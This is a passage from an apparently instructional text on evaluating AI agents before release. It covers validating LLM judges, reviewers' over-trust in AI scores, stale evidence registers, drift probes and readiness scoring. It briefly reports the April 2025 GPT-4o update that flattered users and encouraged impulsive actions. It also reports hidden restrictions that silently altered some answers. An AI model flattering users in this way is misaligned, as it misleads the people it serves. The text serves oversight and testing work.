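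*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If the judge and the human each passed 92% of outputs at random, they would agree on 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 85.3%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

(0.900 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how common failures are. Two people who labelled 80 of Lumivate's conversations also agreed 90% of the time, but their kappa was 0.61. They had marked 15 and 9 conversations as defective, so chance agreement was lower, at 74%.

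Those two reviewers disagreed eight times, and in seven of those disagreements one had found a real defect that the other missed. One person's labels are therefore a weak standard for checking an automated judge. Two people should label each case independently and then settle their differences, and the report should include how often they agreed before settling them.

The report should also give all four counts from the table, since readers can compute any agreement statistic from them. For a release decision, the most useful statistic is usually the share of real failures the judge caught. Here it is 37.5%, but with only eight failures the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 69%.

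### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the team knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate the true pass rate. Let *a* be the share of good outputs that the judge passes and *b* the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge's passes are a mixture of good outputs it passed correctly and bad ones it passed by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × a + (1 − true rate) × (1 − b)

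Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. In the example, *a* is 87 ÷ 92, or 0.946, and *b* is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. The correction lowers an observed pass rate of 90% to 0.275 ÷ 0.321, or about 86%.

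An observed rate of 95%, like the candidate's 190 passes in 200, becomes 0.325 ÷ 0.321, or 101%, which is impossible. Even if every output were good, this judge would fail about 5% of them by mistake, giving a pass rate of 94.6%. Either the 100 labelled outputs gave a poor estimate of the judge's errors, or chance pushed the observed rate up. In both cases, the judge is too weak to support a claim about a pass rate near 95%.

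The 86% figure is not much better. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the scored run and the human labels. For a judge that passed 180 of 200 cases, with error rates estimated from these 100 labels, the interval is about 64% to 100%. The ordinary Wilson interval for 180 of 200, which assumes a perfect judge, is 85% to 93%. Much of the widening comes from dividing by 0.321, which roughly triples any error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor, known as Youden's J, is small.

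More labels help, but even a few hundred may be too few to compare two systems. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 labelled rows to correct the difference between two test conditions. The resulting interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, which the paper concluded could not support a headline result.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. A newer model may write more persuasive wrong answers and fool the judge more often, so the labelled set should include outputs from both the baseline and the candidate. No correction works if the judge reports no failures. For Lumivate's gate, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, although the reviewer had found 23 defects.

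### The AGO judge study

*AGO AI Quality Gate* shows how much judges can differ. A team at Protom, an Italian consulting firm that uses the gate with clients, tested two OpenAI models as judges on RAGBench, a public collection of questions, retrieved documents and answers. Each model scored how well the documents supported the answers in the same 1,200 cases from 12 datasets, following instructions that the team had fixed in advance.

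The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, reached 0.603 (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634), and GPT-4o reached 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807).

The cheaper judge returned every score in the right format with a plausible explanation, so nothing in its output would have warned a user that it was unreliable. Changing the pass threshold did not fix the problem. In an earlier pilot with 300 cases, its AUROC was 0.563, with an interval that included 0.5, so the pilot did not show that it was better than guessing.

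GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.620 on legal contracts to 0.883 on the ExpertQA dataset. With 100 cases per dataset, each figure could be off by about 0.1, which is too little to explain the whole range. The pass threshold caused another problem, which a team measuring only AUROC would have missed. On the DelucionQA dataset, GPT-4o sorted answers well, with an AUROC of 0.800, but at the gate's threshold of 0.8, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.17 with the reference labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

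The reference labels also came from language models, which RAGBench had calibrated against human annotations. If a judge made the same mistakes as those models, its mistakes would have been scored as correct. Both judges are now old, and current models may do better, but a team can't tell how much better on its own cases without labelling some of them.

The paper sets out a protocol for doing that in each new field of use:

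- **Cases.** People label at least 100 cases, including some borderline ones, and the rarer of pass and fail makes up at least 30%. Thirty cases are enough only for a quick check.
- **Labellers.** Two people label independently and then settle their disagreements. Their initial agreement is the ceiling against which the team reads the judge's.
- **Authority.** The judge can at first only send cases to a person. It can block a release once its measured accuracy, including the lower end of the interval, is high enough.
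- **Changes.** The validation covers one judge model, one set of instructions and one threshold. A new model or version needs a new validation, and suppliers can change hosted models without notice.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* used 60 cases for calibration, which would fall short of the 100. Even 100 cases may contain only 30 failures, and if the judge catches 24 of them, the interval for its catch rate is 63% to 90%. If 8% of outputs fail, finding 30 failures by random sampling means labelling about 375 outputs. The judge will appear to catch nearly everything if the failures are taken from outputs it has already flagged, although collecting them that way saves time.

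### Reviewers who trust the score

People often adopt a machine's answer when they see it before forming their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and others after seeing a language model's suggested labels. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The suggestions also made people more confident, but no faster. The themes were open to interpretation and the labellers were not specialists, so the effect may be smaller for a support lead applying a written refund policy.

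Experts miss an AI judge's errors even when they know it can be wrong. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate videos on a five-point scale, then showed them an AI judge's scores. The researchers had altered 34 scores by at least two points, but later excluded eight as invalid tests, leaving 26 planted errors. They had warned the experts to verify the scores, but not that some were deliberately false. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct scores. Even when a score was off by four points, the largest gap possible, they missed the error 45% of the time.

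Dong and colleagues are encouraged because the experts usually trusted the false scores less than the correct ones. The judge also caught a mistake in a biology video that all 12 experts had accepted. A sensible procedure is for reviewers to record their own verdict first, then see the judge's and discuss any differences. This protects their first verdict from the judge's influence, but it does not protect their later check of the judge's score. The experts in this study rated the videos before seeing the judge's scores and still missed most of the planted errors.

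In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI-suggested emissions figures from company reports. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a figure accepted more wrong ones. A review tool should therefore make rejecting an output as quick as approving it, and ask for the correction later. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

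### When an approval step counts as evidence

Companies often list a human approver among an agent's safeguards. Srivastava counts that person as a control only if they have the information, time, competence, authority and independence to notice a problem and override the system. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that needs its own validation.

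The most direct way to test reviewers is to mix known bad outputs into the approval queue and measure how many they catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Suppose the invented company plants 40 improper refund requests over a month, with the payments disabled, and the approver stops 30. The catch rate is 75%, with an interval of 60% to 86%. The release report can then include a measured result for the approver, as it does for the server-side check.

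The planted errors should include some that look normal, such as an ordinary refund sent to the wrong account. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. The participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for their catch rate in other settings too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

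The test also needs a realistic workload. An approver who handles 240 requests in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, that person can do only 96 a day, and a test on a quiet afternoon would provide little evidence of how they handle the other 144. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also let automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

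Override rates are an easy way to check human reviewers between tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. If 3% of the agent's refund requests are improper, an approver who sees 1,000 of them should reject about 30. Only two rejections would suggest that the approver is accepting requests without reviewing them.

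Finally, the approver must be able to stop the agent or the release without permission from the team whose deadline is at stake, because a reviewer who can only comment may find problems without being able to prevent them.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh reviewers' doubts against good test results when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the decision went wrong. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

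Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

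The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish known limitations with each update, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. That August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had substantially improved on sycophancy, but an improvement in the model does not show whether the new process would catch the next unexpected problem.

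The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the testers. He has a point, but the testers' warning was vague. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so one bad launch isn't enough evidence that a tester's unease should always block a release.

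To test a vague doubt about a new version, a team can ask the testers to save the conversations that bothered them. It can then run the old and new versions on similar prompts and have other people compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the team releases the system anyway, the report should record the doubt, how the team investigated it, and who decided to go ahead.

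## Finding evidence that has gone stale

A week after testing the candidate, the invented company raises its refund limit from $100 to $150. To pass the test case from the August ticket, the agent must still refuse a $140 refund, so an agent that correctly follows the new policy fails. The suite and the report haven't changed, but the pass rate no longer shows how well the agent applies the company's policy.

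*Stale evidence* is a result that no longer supports the claim it once supported, because the system, the test or the world has changed. Reynolds lists five things that must match before evidence from one study can support a claim about another setting: the object, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If one differs, someone has to show separately that the difference doesn't matter. The same requirements apply when a company uses evidence from October to support a claim about its system in December.

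### Causes, signs and checks

| What changed | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model, or how the supplier runs it | Scores, reply lengths or response times shift although the company changed nothing | Rerun a fixed set of cases and compare with the results at release |
| The company's prompts, tools or permissions | The running configuration doesn't match the hash in the report | Compare the two configurations and rerun the cases that the change could affect |
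| The judge | The pass rate moves, but people reading the transcripts see no difference | Have the current judge rescore saved transcripts |
| What customers ask for | More escalations, and tickets that fit no test category | Compare recent tickets with the suite |
| The right answers | Failures cluster in cases labelled under an old policy | List the cases by policy version and relabel the outdated ones |
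| The difficulty of the cases, through leaks or better models | Every version passes nearly everything, but complaints continue | Search for leaks, and run new private cases beside the old ones |
| Attackers' methods | Saved attacks still fail, while new ones succeed against similar systems | Give testers a fresh attempt budget to adapt their attacks |

Saved transcripts help separate these causes. If the judge now gives last month's transcripts lower scores than it did last month, the judge has changed and needs to be validated again. If the old transcripts keep their scores but new runs of the same cases score worse, the fault is probably in the agent or the test equipment.

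If customers' requests or attackers' methods change, the pass rate may stay the same because the suite doesn't include the new requests or attacks. The result is then stale even if the suite was rerun recently.

### Why age alone is a poor test

Discarding any result older than, say, 90 days would be the simplest rule, but an unreliable one, because results can go stale at very different ages. The new refund limit made a one-week-old result stale, while a test of the server-side refund check could stay valid for a year if nobody changes the check or anything around it.

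*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured the age of the models in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. At publication, the newest model named in each study had been out for a median of 281 days (range 11 to 939). In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Seven studies gave an exact model version, and three clearly reran some of their tests on a successor.

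A study's date did not reliably indicate how old its models were. The median model age was 56 days in preprints and 395 days in journal articles, but the newest models in three preprints posted on July 15, 2026, were roughly 455 to 722 days old.

Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a claim's *currency*, which is how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools or the surrounding systems have changed. The claim "The agent handles 95% of requests correctly" can become false as soon as one of these changes, even though it will always be true that the candidate passed 190 of 200 cases on December 1. Claims about accuracy, rankings, refusals and cost tend to lose currency quickly. Findings about how people trust or use a system often last longer, although they too depend on the product people were using.

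When a full rerun is too expensive, Iacono suggests choosing in advance a small set of cases that could change the conclusion, such as borderline cases and serious failures, and running only those on the new model. The refund team might choose its 60 over-limit and wrong-account cases. It is not yet known whether this smaller set predicts the result of a full rerun.

Iacono chose the audit's 40 studies for variety, so the figures don't estimate how common old models are in AI research. Every study included an OpenAI model. One person did all the coding, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped find studies and calculate results. The audit counted days but not newer releases or changes to tools, routing and judges. It did not rerun the studies, so it can't show how many of their conclusions had become wrong.

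A formula for ageing evidence has a similar problem. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, describe confidence in a decision as decaying exponentially until someone renews the evidence:

confidence at time t ≈ initial confidence × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date of the evidence and λ is the rate of decay. Suppose confidence starts at 0.95 and the decision requires at least 0.80. If λ is 0.05 a month, the evidence lasts about 3.4 months. If λ is 0.01, it lasts about 17 months. How long the evidence lasts depends almost entirely on λ, and the paper gives no measured value of λ for any system. As illustrations, it suggests that evidence might last years for a stable classifier and only weeks for an agent in a shifting market.

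In a footnote, Srivastava and Sah call the curve illustrative and say that real decay is often discontinuous. The formula also falls to zero, whereas elsewhere in the paper confidence falls to the level it would have with no evidence. They sensibly advise scheduling retests by how fast the evidence decays rather than by habit, but nobody can follow this advice precisely without a way to estimate λ.

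The refund cases lost their value on the day the policy changed. A team will usually do better to record what each result depends on and watch for changes to those things. A review date is still a useful backup, because some changes go unrecorded.

### R-BED's evidence register

Srivastava's Evidence Validity Register follows this approach. Evidence comes up for review when its date arrives or when something it depends on changes, whichever happens first. Here is an entry for the server-side refund check, with invented dates and conditions:

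| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The server rejects over-limit refunds, with at most 10% getting through |
| Test and traces | 60 forced requests, none completed, with a link to the logs |
| Configuration | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data and controls |
| Tested conditions | Sandbox copy of the payment gateway, normal load |
| Date and owner | December 1, 2026, head of payments |
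| Uncertainty | Upper 95% bound of 6.0% |
| Review date and hard expiry | March 1 and June 1, 2027 |
| Invalidation triggers | A completed over-limit refund, or a new version of the model, refund tool or authorization service |
| Required reassessment | Repeat the 60 forced requests |
| Dependencies | Model and authorization service critical, prompt relevant |
| Does the release depend on it? | Yes |

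The hard expiry is optional, and triggers are compulsory only for claims tied to severe or irreversible harm. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. The register then combines that size with the declared dependency:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
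| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means no new decision can rely on the evidence until someone reruns the test, though the existing release can rely on it until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava offers these outcomes as defaults that an organisation can tighten, and did not derive them from data.

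Six rules govern the register:

1. Only declared dependencies count. If a record declares none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest.
2. A claim with invalid evidence becomes unresolved. A claim whose evidence needs a retest stays supported until the deadline, but can't justify giving the agent more authority.
3. If the release depends on evidence that needs a retest or is invalid, the person or body that authorized the release must review it.
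4. The authorization cannot outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on.
5. A supported claim about severe or irreversible harm needs at least one record, and expired evidence cannot support it.
6. The register does not model many patches adding up, so the organisation should set its own limit on them.

Srivastava applies the defaults to four records for the refund agent:

| Evidence | Prompt patch | Minor model update | Major model change |
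|---|---|---|---|
| Server rejects over-limit refunds | No effect | Retest | Invalid |
| Monitoring drill | No effect | No effect | Review |
| Server protects other customers' data | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Detection-speed drill | No effect | No effect | No effect |

After a major model change, the claim about over-limit refunds becomes unresolved. The team has to repeat the over-limit refund test and the customer-data test. It doesn't have to repeat the monitoring drill, which measures how quickly the company detects a bad refund, but someone has to check whether the drill still applies.

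The results in this example also depend heavily on the declarations, which Srivastava reconstructed to fit an existing table. Both server-side checks work outside the model, and testers forced the requests in both tests, yet the first record lists the model as critical and the second lists it as only relevant. A new model is unlikely to change how the server compares an amount with a limit, so "invalid" seems too strict for the first record. A review would make more sense, in case the new model can reach payment by a route the testers never tried, such as splitting one large refund into several small ones.

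By contrast, both the model and the prompt are critical to the pass rate on ordinary tickets, for which the example has no record. A prompt patch would therefore call for a review of that pass rate, a minor model update would call for a retest, and a major model change would invalidate the result.

### Undeclared dependencies and small changes

The first rule protects a record that declares no dependencies, but not one that leaves out one important component. If the record for the pass rate lists the agent's model and prompt but not the judge, the register will treat the pass rate as unaffected when the supplier updates the judge. Srivastava calls an undeclared dependency a defect in the record, but the register cannot detect one. Its list of component types also omits judges, reference answers, customers and attackers, so the team has to add these itself, for instance as invalidation triggers.

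People often don't know what a result depends on. In guidance for teams using its coding agent, Anthropic gives the example of someone who shortens the agent's instructions and removes the line telling it not to log response contents. The line looks redundant because other safeguards keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. Without that instruction, the agent logs a whole response, including a customer's name and phone number from a free-text field that nobody had tagged. A rerun of the test suite catches the mistake before the change goes live.

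A team can find some missing dependencies by checking the logs of each test run for models, tools, data sources or settings that are not in its record. The team can also remove one component or line of the prompt at a time and see whether the result changes.

The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a short instruction to Claude Code that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

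Most people would call that edit a patch, so under R-BED's defaults it would not have affected any evidence that listed the prompt as relevant. Listing the prompt as critical would have triggered a review, but a reviewer who saw several weeks of clean results would probably have approved the change. Only a broader test revealed the problem. Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

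Small changes can also add up. If ten patches each lower the refund agent's pass rate by half a point, the rate falls from 95% to 90%, but a suite of 200 cases has almost no chance of detecting any one of those drops. In 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent was getting steadily worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault and believed the cause was a combination of gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems.

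The remedy is to compare each candidate with both the previous version and the last fully tested one. The team can also set a limit, for example by treating the fifth patch since the last full test as a minor change. The right number is a matter of judgment, and R-BED doesn't suggest one.

### The register or a full rerun

Rerunning everything after every change avoids most of these problems with declarations. The invented company's 200 automated cases are few enough to rerun each time. Anthropic's guidance recommends running a suite of 20 to 50 real tasks on a schedule and whenever the agent's configuration changes, though the company would need a larger suite to detect small drops.

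Other evidence takes much more work to renew. Planting errors in the approval queue takes a month, validating the judge requires people to label outputs, and an independent reviewer has to repeat the forced refunds. If the company had to renew all of this after every prompt edit, it would either stop improving the prompt or quietly stop following the rule.

A reasonable compromise is to rerun the automated suite after every change and use the register for evidence that is expensive to reproduce. The team should list a dependency as critical until someone has a reason to downgrade it, because an unnecessary retest wastes some work, while missing a necessary one leaves the company relying on a result that may be wrong. The amount of work needed to maintain the register is unknown, so a small company might start with the five or six results that its release depends on most.

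### Changes under an unchanged model name

A change can affect the register only if someone reports it. When a company rents its model from a supplier, the model's behaviour may change without an announcement, and sometimes without the supplier knowing.

A company can reduce this risk by choosing a fixed version. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), Anthropic's pinned identifiers refer to frozen snapshots, while the model behind OpenAI's tier names, such as Sol, can change. The company must still move to another model when Anthropic retires the pinned one, which it does with 60 days' notice. Pinning also fixes only the model, so the supplier can still change the servers and software that run it.

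Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults of this kind. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. After a routine load-balancing change on August 29, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

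Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other came from a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, and sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests did not capture the decline that users reported. The company says this was because the tests were noisy, Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault began, the incident's status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), announced that the company had identified the causes.

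The effect of the faults also depended on the service used to reach the model. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms. A company testing through Bedrock would have learned very little about the quality its customers received through Anthropic's own service.

In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again while the model names stayed the same. Besides the instruction about short replies, Anthropic found two other causes:

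- On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It announced the change in the product, but most users kept the new default, and it reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had chosen its actions. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, and Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

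None of these changes affected the API, the service through which companies connect their own software to the model.

Suppliers can also deliberately change a system's behaviour without telling anyone. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden restrictions on some requests about developing large language models. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the restrictions could alter an answer without the user knowing why. Anthropic did not warn users or send the requests to another model. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), gives Anthropic's estimate that the restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew them on June 10, after two days, and later called the secrecy a mistake. It now shows a message when it blocks such a request, and it denies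 having trained Claude to sabotage users' work.

Status pages can alert customers to a problem without explaining it. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened with a notice that the company was investigating a potential issue in three API services. Such a notice gives a company using that model good reason to run its own tests immediately.

### Running a fixed probe set

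A *probe set* is a fixed group of test cases that a team runs on a schedule to detect changes nobody has announced. The size of the set determines how small a change it can detect. Suppose the agent normally passes 90% of the probes, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of independent cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 252

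The 1.645 sets the one-sided 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 sets the 80% chance of detection. With 250 cases, the team expects 25 failures and would investigate at about 33 failures. The calculation assumes that the normal pass rate is known, so the team should run the set several times at release. If the team compares one new sample with one old sample, each sample needs about 540 cases.

A 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a daily test. Over 30 days with no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. If the team reruns the set after each alarm and acts only when the second run also fails, it can expect about one false alarm a year. It would have a 64% chance of detecting a real fall to 85% on the first day and an 87% chance of detecting it by the second.

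Another method is to add up small declines over time. aistupidlevel.info's *AI drift detection* describes a tracker that does this with the Page-Hinkley test. Each day, the tracker measures how far the median score has fallen below its running average, subtracts a small tolerance and adds the result to a total. The test signals a change when the total passes an alarm level. Suppose the tolerance is 1, the alarm level is 12 and, for simplicity, the average stays at 90. Scores of 86, 85, 87 and 84 add 3, 4, 2 and 5, so the total reaches 14 on the fourth day, although no single score looked alarming. A very slow decline can pull the running average down with it, so the team should also compare each score with the fixed result from release.

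The documented incidents show what else a probe set needs:

- **The customers' route.** The probes should go through the same product, region and default settings that customers use. Testing the API would have missed all three Claude Code problems in 2026.
- **Realistic sessions.** Some cases should include long conversations and pauses of more than an hour. The team should spread runs over the day and use several accounts, since a fault may affect only some servers.
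- **Simple measurements.** Reply length, response time, refusals, tool calls and unexpected characters can reveal a fault before the pass rate moves. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters after the 2025 incident.
- **A control.** The team should run the same probes on a model that it keeps unchanged on its own computers. If both models get worse on the same day, the test equipment is the likely cause.

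LiveNerf, a public tracker described in techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, already uses some of these ideas. Every day it runs the same 78 hard questions on Claude Opus 5.5 through Claude Code, alongside a control model. It had found no change through October 23, 2026. The next day, a widely read post suggested that Opus 5.5 had got worse, but LiveNerf had no completed results for that period, so it could neither confirm nor refute the complaint. It also fixes the reasoning effort, so it would have missed a change in the default like the one in March. Its author has flagged eight answers that look wrong and 30 ambiguous questions, and recalculates the results without them.

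Even a well-designed probe set will miss faults that affect few requests. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong servers and fail ten percentage points more often than usual. The overall pass rate falls by only 1.6 points, and detecting that drop with the same reliability would take about 2,300 cases. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, a 90% pass rate would have fallen by only 0.7 points even if all of those requests had failed. Restrictions on 0.03% of traffic would be even harder to find, unless the probes happened to cover the restricted subject.

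Users found the problems first in both the 2025 and 2026 incidents at Anthropic, so the refund team should track complaints, corrections and reopened tickets alongside its probes. Complaints are noisy, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation, but they cover every kind of request. A cluster of similar complaints is a good reason to write new probes for that kind of request and run them straight away.

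### Comparing the suite with current requests

A probe set holds the questions constant, so it cannot detect a change in what customers ask. To detect that change, the team should compare recent tickets with those from the time of the original test, not with the suite, which never matched ordinary traffic.

Suppose the company introduces gift cards after the release. A person sorts a random sample of 500 recent tickets into the suite's categories:

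| Category | Share at release | Share now | Candidate's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 80% | 60% | 98.3% |
| Refunds within the limit | 19% | 32% | 97.5% |
| Over-limit or wrong-account requests | 1% | 3% | 88.3% |
| Gift-card refunds | 0% | 5% | Unknown |

At release, the traffic-weighted pass rate was 98.1%. With the new traffic shares, it is between about 93% (if the agent fails every gift-card request) and about 98% (if it passes them all). The first three categories have barely affected the average. Nearly all the new uncertainty comes from gift-card requests, which the suite doesn't cover, so the team should write cases for them before spending more time on the old categories.

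Category shares can stay the same while the requests within a category change. Customers may start sending screenshots, writing in another language or asking for several refunds at once. A reviewer can take 200 recent tickets and check whether the suite has a similar case for each one. If 12 have no similar case, the suite misses an estimated 6% of requests, with a Wilson interval of 3.5% to 10.2%.

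For a larger sample, the team can train a simple classifier to distinguish recent tickets from those at release. An AUROC near 0.5 on tickets held back from training means the classifier can't tell the two groups apart. A high AUROC means something has changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a new email signature, so a person still has to read the tickets the model classifies most confidently.

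Some changes will be responses to the agent itself. Srivastava and Sah point out that customers learn to game chatbots, and that professionals who rely on a system's recommendations for years can lose their independent judgment. Evidence about the company's human approver can therefore go stale too. An approver who caught 75% of planted errors in the first month may catch fewer after a year of seeing mostly correct requests, even if the agent and the approval screen haven't changed. The team should repeat the test on a schedule, with new errors that the approver hasn't seen.

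Each serious production failure should also become a test case. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for the incident write the case, and that the company track how long this takes. If a wrong gift-card refund in December doesn't become a test case until March, every release in between is tested against a suite with a known gap.

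## Combining the evidence into a release decision

When the tests are over, the person approving the refund agent's release has a pass rate, some attack results, a catch rate for the human reviewer and perhaps a few results that are missing or stale. These come in different units, and some matter far more than others. A team can average them into a score or write rules about which results stop a release. Most published methods do some of both and differ most in how they treat a missing result.

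### Weighted averages

Maiorano, who works at Lumytics, built a harness that computes a readiness score from up to six metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1. The team picks one of three sets of weights. The "risk-first" set gives 25% to policy compliance, 20% to faithfulness (whether answers stick to the retrieved documents), 15% each to workflow success, retrieval and response time, and 10% to cost.

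Suppose a system scores 0.9 on five metrics and 0.4 on faithfulness. Its readiness score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the faithfulness test crashes, the harness averages the five remaining metrics and the score rises to 0.90. With a release threshold of 0.85, the system would pass only because the test crashed.

The harness has two protections against this. It lists missing metrics next to the score, and a policy violation fails the release gate however high the score. In this example only the list would help, because poor faithfulness is not a policy violation. A safer summary would give the range of possible scores, here from 0.72 if faithfulness were 0 to 0.92 if it were 1.

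In Maiorano's tests, the policy gate correctly rejected both versions in which the prompt lacked its safety instructions. Policy compliance had fallen from 97% to zero on one set of 60 tickets and from 93% to zero on another. Routing accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so a team that watched only routing would have seen an improvement. The gate also rejected a prompt whose results on one dataset had dropped by one to three points. That drop is only a case or two in 60 and may have been noise.

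Maiorano also ranked the same runs under three alternative sets of weights. In eight of ten comparisons, at least one alternative changed which run came first. The other two seem to have had only one run to rank.

### The ProofAgent Index

An ordinary average lets a good result make up for a bad one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tries to limit this with the ProofAgent Index, which is developed by Bousetouane's employer, ProofAI. Each agent gets four ratings from 0 to 100, for its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance evidence, and its governance (such as ownership, monitoring and rollback plans). The index is the geometric mean of these ratings, which with equal weights is the fourth root of their product.

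For ratings of 95, 90, 90 and 30, the geometric mean is about 69 and the ordinary mean is about 76. The low rating reduces the geometric mean more, but the other three still make up for much of it. Bousetouane's experiments used thresholds of 65 for "ready with caveats" and 85 for "ready". An agent with these ratings, including 30 for governance, would therefore be "ready with caveats" and would remain so unless its governance rating fell below 24.

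For this reason the index also has *hard blocks*. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach in tool use or missing required compliance evidence caps the final score at 64, just below the lower threshold. An agent that lacks evidence for any of the four ratings also gets a blocking cap. Reports show the score before and after the cap because a blocked agent can improve a lot without its final score changing.

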